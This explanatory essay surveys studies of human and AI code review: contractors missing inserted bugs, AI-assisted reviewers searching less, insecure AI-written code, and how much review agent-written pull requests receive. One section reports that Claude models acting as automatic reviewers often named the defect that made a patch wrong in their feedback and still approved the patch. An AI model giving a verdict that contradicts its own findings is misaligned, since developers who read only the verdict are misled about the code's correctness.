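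The experiment had no human-written assertions, so the 49 percent may have more to do with assertions than with AI. Kaufman and colleagues also used only functions for which the models had produced both a right and a wrong assertion, and they left out trivial ones, so a typical AI mistake could be easier to spot than the ones they chose.

### Paid reviewers and inserted bugs

OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and trains its models on the ratings. If the contractors overlook bugs, the training rewards faulty code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested how well such contractors review code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors had first inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes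 per piece.

The reviewers caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, and fewer than CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code. OpenAI had asked the people inserting the bugs to pick ones that a model missed at least once in three attempts, so the selection did not favour the models. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower catch rate mainly to their shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely have beaten the models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, but it also had a practical reason to want an accurate one, because its training depended on these reviewers.

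A second set of code contained bugs that contractors had already flagged during ordinary work on ChatGPT. People generally find these bugs easier to spot, as would be expected, since someone had already found each one. As with Fagan's 82 percent, the count excludes bugs that nobody noticed.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a change is faulty. Le and colleagues had 35 professional developers assess 189 patches, with five independent judgements of each. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), all five agreed on 118 patches (62.4 percent). If every judgement was yes or no, the other 71 patches each had one or two dissenters, so between 7.5 and 15 percent of all judgements went against the majority. A team with one reviewer per change would get a minority verdict about that often. The majority could be wrong too, because these developers did not maintain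 the projects. Automatically generated tests also later exposed errors in the labels of several patches that earlier checks had accepted.

### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

The best-known finding about AI and insecure code concerns people writing code, not reviewing it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, who reported that people who used an AI assistant for security-related tasks wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. One task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. When McAleese and colleagues gave this task to ChatGPT, it wrote a function that checked whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir_old/passwords` also starts with `/safedir`, so the function would open a file that it should refuse.

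A developer who tries the function on one file inside the directory and one somewhere else entirely will see it work both times, which may partly explain the misplaced confidence. Ordinary tests check that code does what it should, so they can miss security flaws, which usually involve code doing something it shouldn't. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* also cites BaxBench, a collection of programming tasks in which roughly half of the AI-generated server programs that worked correctly were open to attack.

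Later observations suggest that people still seldom look for security problems that nobody has mentioned. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers observed 14 sessions of programming with AI assistance, and only two participants caught such a problem. One noticed that generated code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it mentioned attacks that flood a site with traffic, which the participant said they hadn't thought of. The remaining twelve either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

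Two in fourteen is close to the one-fifth of reviewers who noticed a missing range check in human-written code. The fault in the profile example was also a missing check. The sessions included few people and no group working without AI, so they can't show that AI made anyone less careful. But one extra question was enough for one participant, which fits Braz and colleagues' finding that a warning helps people who have the knowledge but aren't using it.

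### Reviewing with an AI review at hand

Many teams now let an AI system comment on a change before a person does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the person's review. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 professional developers review the programs. They had taken the programs from public code collections or written them themselves, so the experiment is about AI-assisted review, not AI-written code.

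Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition, they had no help. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, extend or discard. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written this review but presented it as automatically generated, to find out how people would use a perfect tool. Each condition had 24 reviews.

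| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With GPT-4's help, developers reported about four more issues per review but did not find a larger share of the planted ones. Most of the extra issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2, the additional issues people found unaided 1.8, and GPT-4's additional issues 1.6. The two raters agreed only weakly, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact averages. In one comment, GPT-4 wrote that a method's logic was sound and that it might benefit from comments. GPT-4 also missed a planted bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked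 for hexadecimal (base 16).

GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found about 50 percent. If the two had missed issues independently, together they would have found about 71 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71

Some shortfall is normal, because people and models both tend to find the easy issues. But finding no more than people did unaided suggests that the developers searched less when they had a review to start from. Their comments support this. Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept about 7 of its 9 issues and added fewer than 5 of their own, compared with nearly 8 when they started from nothing. They also concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed to. When three developers reviewed the same number-conversion program unaided, they raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented, compared with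 three such issues for the three developers who started from GPT-4's review.

GPT-4's help may still affect how many issues developers find, even though the medians are equal. After adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience, the estimated odds ratio is almost exactly 1, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2. A developer who finds half of the issues alone might therefore find anywhere from a third to two thirds with GPT-4's help. The 50 percent also isn't a detection rate for bugs, because most of the planted issues (78 percent in the Java programs and 64 percent in the Python programs) made the code harder to maintain without making it do anything wrong.

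Neither kind of AI review saved time or made developers more confident. Even with the complete review, they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They kept nearly all of its comments, which was right in this case, but the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated a convincing but false comment.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has written her own. Dana would then check `late_fee` against the library's rule before seeing that the AI had flagged a missing code comment. The order probably matters less when the model is much better than the reviewer. In the OpenAI experiment, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments also seldom added any of their own, yet they wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors without help and reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone. They missed little by following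 CriticGPT because it found more bugs than they did. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 found slightly fewer issues than the developers, so the issues they missed by following it roughly offset the ones it helped them find.

### AI reviewers that describe a defect and approve it

Teams can also let an AI system decide by itself whether to accept a change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models in this role. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs such a check on every change, so they have an interest in the subject, though the results don't make the product look good. The models reviewed 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later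 check of the labels.

The models accepted between 45 and 51 percent of the wrong patches at the highest of three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering, and between 65 and 78 percent at the lowest. They rarely rejected correct patches. If a sixth of incoming patches were wrong, which is about the share of Django patches that the stricter tests reject, 83 percent of accepted patches would be correct without a reviewer and 91 percent with the best reviewer in the experiment.

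Across all settings, the models together accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong. Similarly, a reviewer might write that `late_fee` charges 2 dollars for a book four days late, then approve the function even though the library now charges 50 cents. A developer who reads only the verdict would miss the warning. A detection rate therefore also depends on whether researchers count a defect as caught when the reviewer mentions it or only when the reviewer rejects the patch.

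Some of these approvals may have been right. The models had instructions to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that matters. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Language models made that judgement and decided which reviews had named the defect, and no person checked either. Only six patches clearly violated a stated requirement, and the strongest model at high effort accepted just one of them. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that the models did better when the requirement was explicit.

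### Who reviews agent-written pull requests

Records from public projects show how much review AI-written changes get, but not how many defects reviewers miss. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a large collection of GitHub projects merged agent-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, similar to the share for human-written ones.

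Whether that is a return to normal care depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Suppose Ana tells an agent to write `late_fee`, reads the result and merges it. She has reviewed the code if the agent counts as its author, but if she counts as the author, nobody has reviewed it. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code. They also cite research by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, the opposite of the trend across projects.

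The amount of discussion is equally hard to interpret. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code, which conflicts with the finding that AI-written code gets less discussion. Different projects and ways of counting could explain the conflict. More rounds could mean that reviewers found more defects or that the code was harder to understand. The paper also reports that projects adopted 56.5 percent of human reviewers' code suggestions but only 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' suggestions, so an AI reviewer can make many suggestions that lead to few changes.

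In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests, selected from more than 33,000 written by coding agents. They scanned each project before and after the change and counted only new warnings. The change introduced at least one possible weakness in 104 of the pull requests (15.4 percent). Projects merged 354 of the 675, including, according to Rabbi and colleagues, many of the 104. The pull request with the most warnings (109) was not merged.

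However, a scanner warning isn't a confirmed vulnerability. More than a third of the warnings concerned search patterns that can become very slow on certain inputs, which is dangerous in a public website but often harmless elsewhere. A reviewer who judged such a pattern safe would look the same in the data as one who never noticed it. Scanners also miss flaws such as the unprotected profile update. Rabbi and colleagues had no human-written pull requests for comparison, so the 15.4 percent doesn't show that agents introduce more weaknesses than people do.

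### Why more incidents need not mean worse review

AI tools let people submit more code. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects in which lines added rose by 281 percent in the first month after the projects adopted the Cursor agent, although the gain faded after two months. They also cite records from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91 percent in teams that used AI heavily. Those records come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so benefits when managers believe AI adoption needs measuring. The increase in review time could mean that reviewers read more carefully, that they had larger changes to read, or, if the software counts waiting time, that changes waited longer in a queue.

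When incidents rise after a company adopts AI, it is tempting to blame reviewers for waving code through. But the number of defects that escape review depends on three quantities:

escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − detection rate)

The following numbers are invented. Before adopting AI, a team that maintains library software submits 50 changes a month with an average of 0.4 defects each, or 20 defects in total. Its reviewers catch 12 of them (60 percent) and miss 8.

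| Invented case | Changes | Defects per change | Detection rate | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 0.4 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| More changes | 100 | 0.4 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Worse code | 50 | 0.8 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Worse review | 50 | 0.4 | 20% | 4 | 16 |

Twice as many defects escape in each of the last three cases, but review got worse in only one. In the case with twice as many changes, the reviewers are as good as before and catch twice as many defects. To keep the number of escaped defects at 8, they would have to improve and catch 32 out of 40, or 80 percent.

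A company that reports only its incidents can't tell these cases apart. The number of escaped defects per change stays at 0.16 when only the volume grows but doubles to 0.32 in the other two cases. Counting the defects that reviewers caught would separate worse code (24 caught) from worse review (4 caught). In practice, these causes occur together. If the team submits 100 changes and its overloaded reviewers catch only half of the 40 defects, 20 escape, whereas 16 would have escaped if the reviewers had kept up.

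The evidence doesn't establish whether AI writes worse code than people do. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran automatic checkers over a large set of Python functions and found 429,247 problems in the human-written versions. ChatGPT's and DeepSeek-Coder's versions had fewer, and Qwen-Coder's had more. Leaving out some of the warnings cut the human total to about 227,000, close to ChatGPT's. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) gives the same human total, so it probably isn't independent evidence. Many of the warnings in both papers are about structural issues that would never cause an incident, such as a class with too few public methods.

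The number of incidents is also an imperfect measure of escaped defects. One defect can cause several incidents or none, and some incidents have nothing to do with code. Amazon says this was true of the incident in which an engineer followed advice from an outdated wiki. A company that adopts AI may also change its staffing, release schedule or monitoring in the same year, and better monitoring alone would increase the number of recorded incidents.

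A team could measure whether its code review has changed by planting defects in practice code changes before and after adopting AI, then comparing the share that reviewers catch. About two dozen planted defects in each period would probably be enough to detect a drop from 60 to 20 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 50 percent, the team would need nearly 400 in each period.
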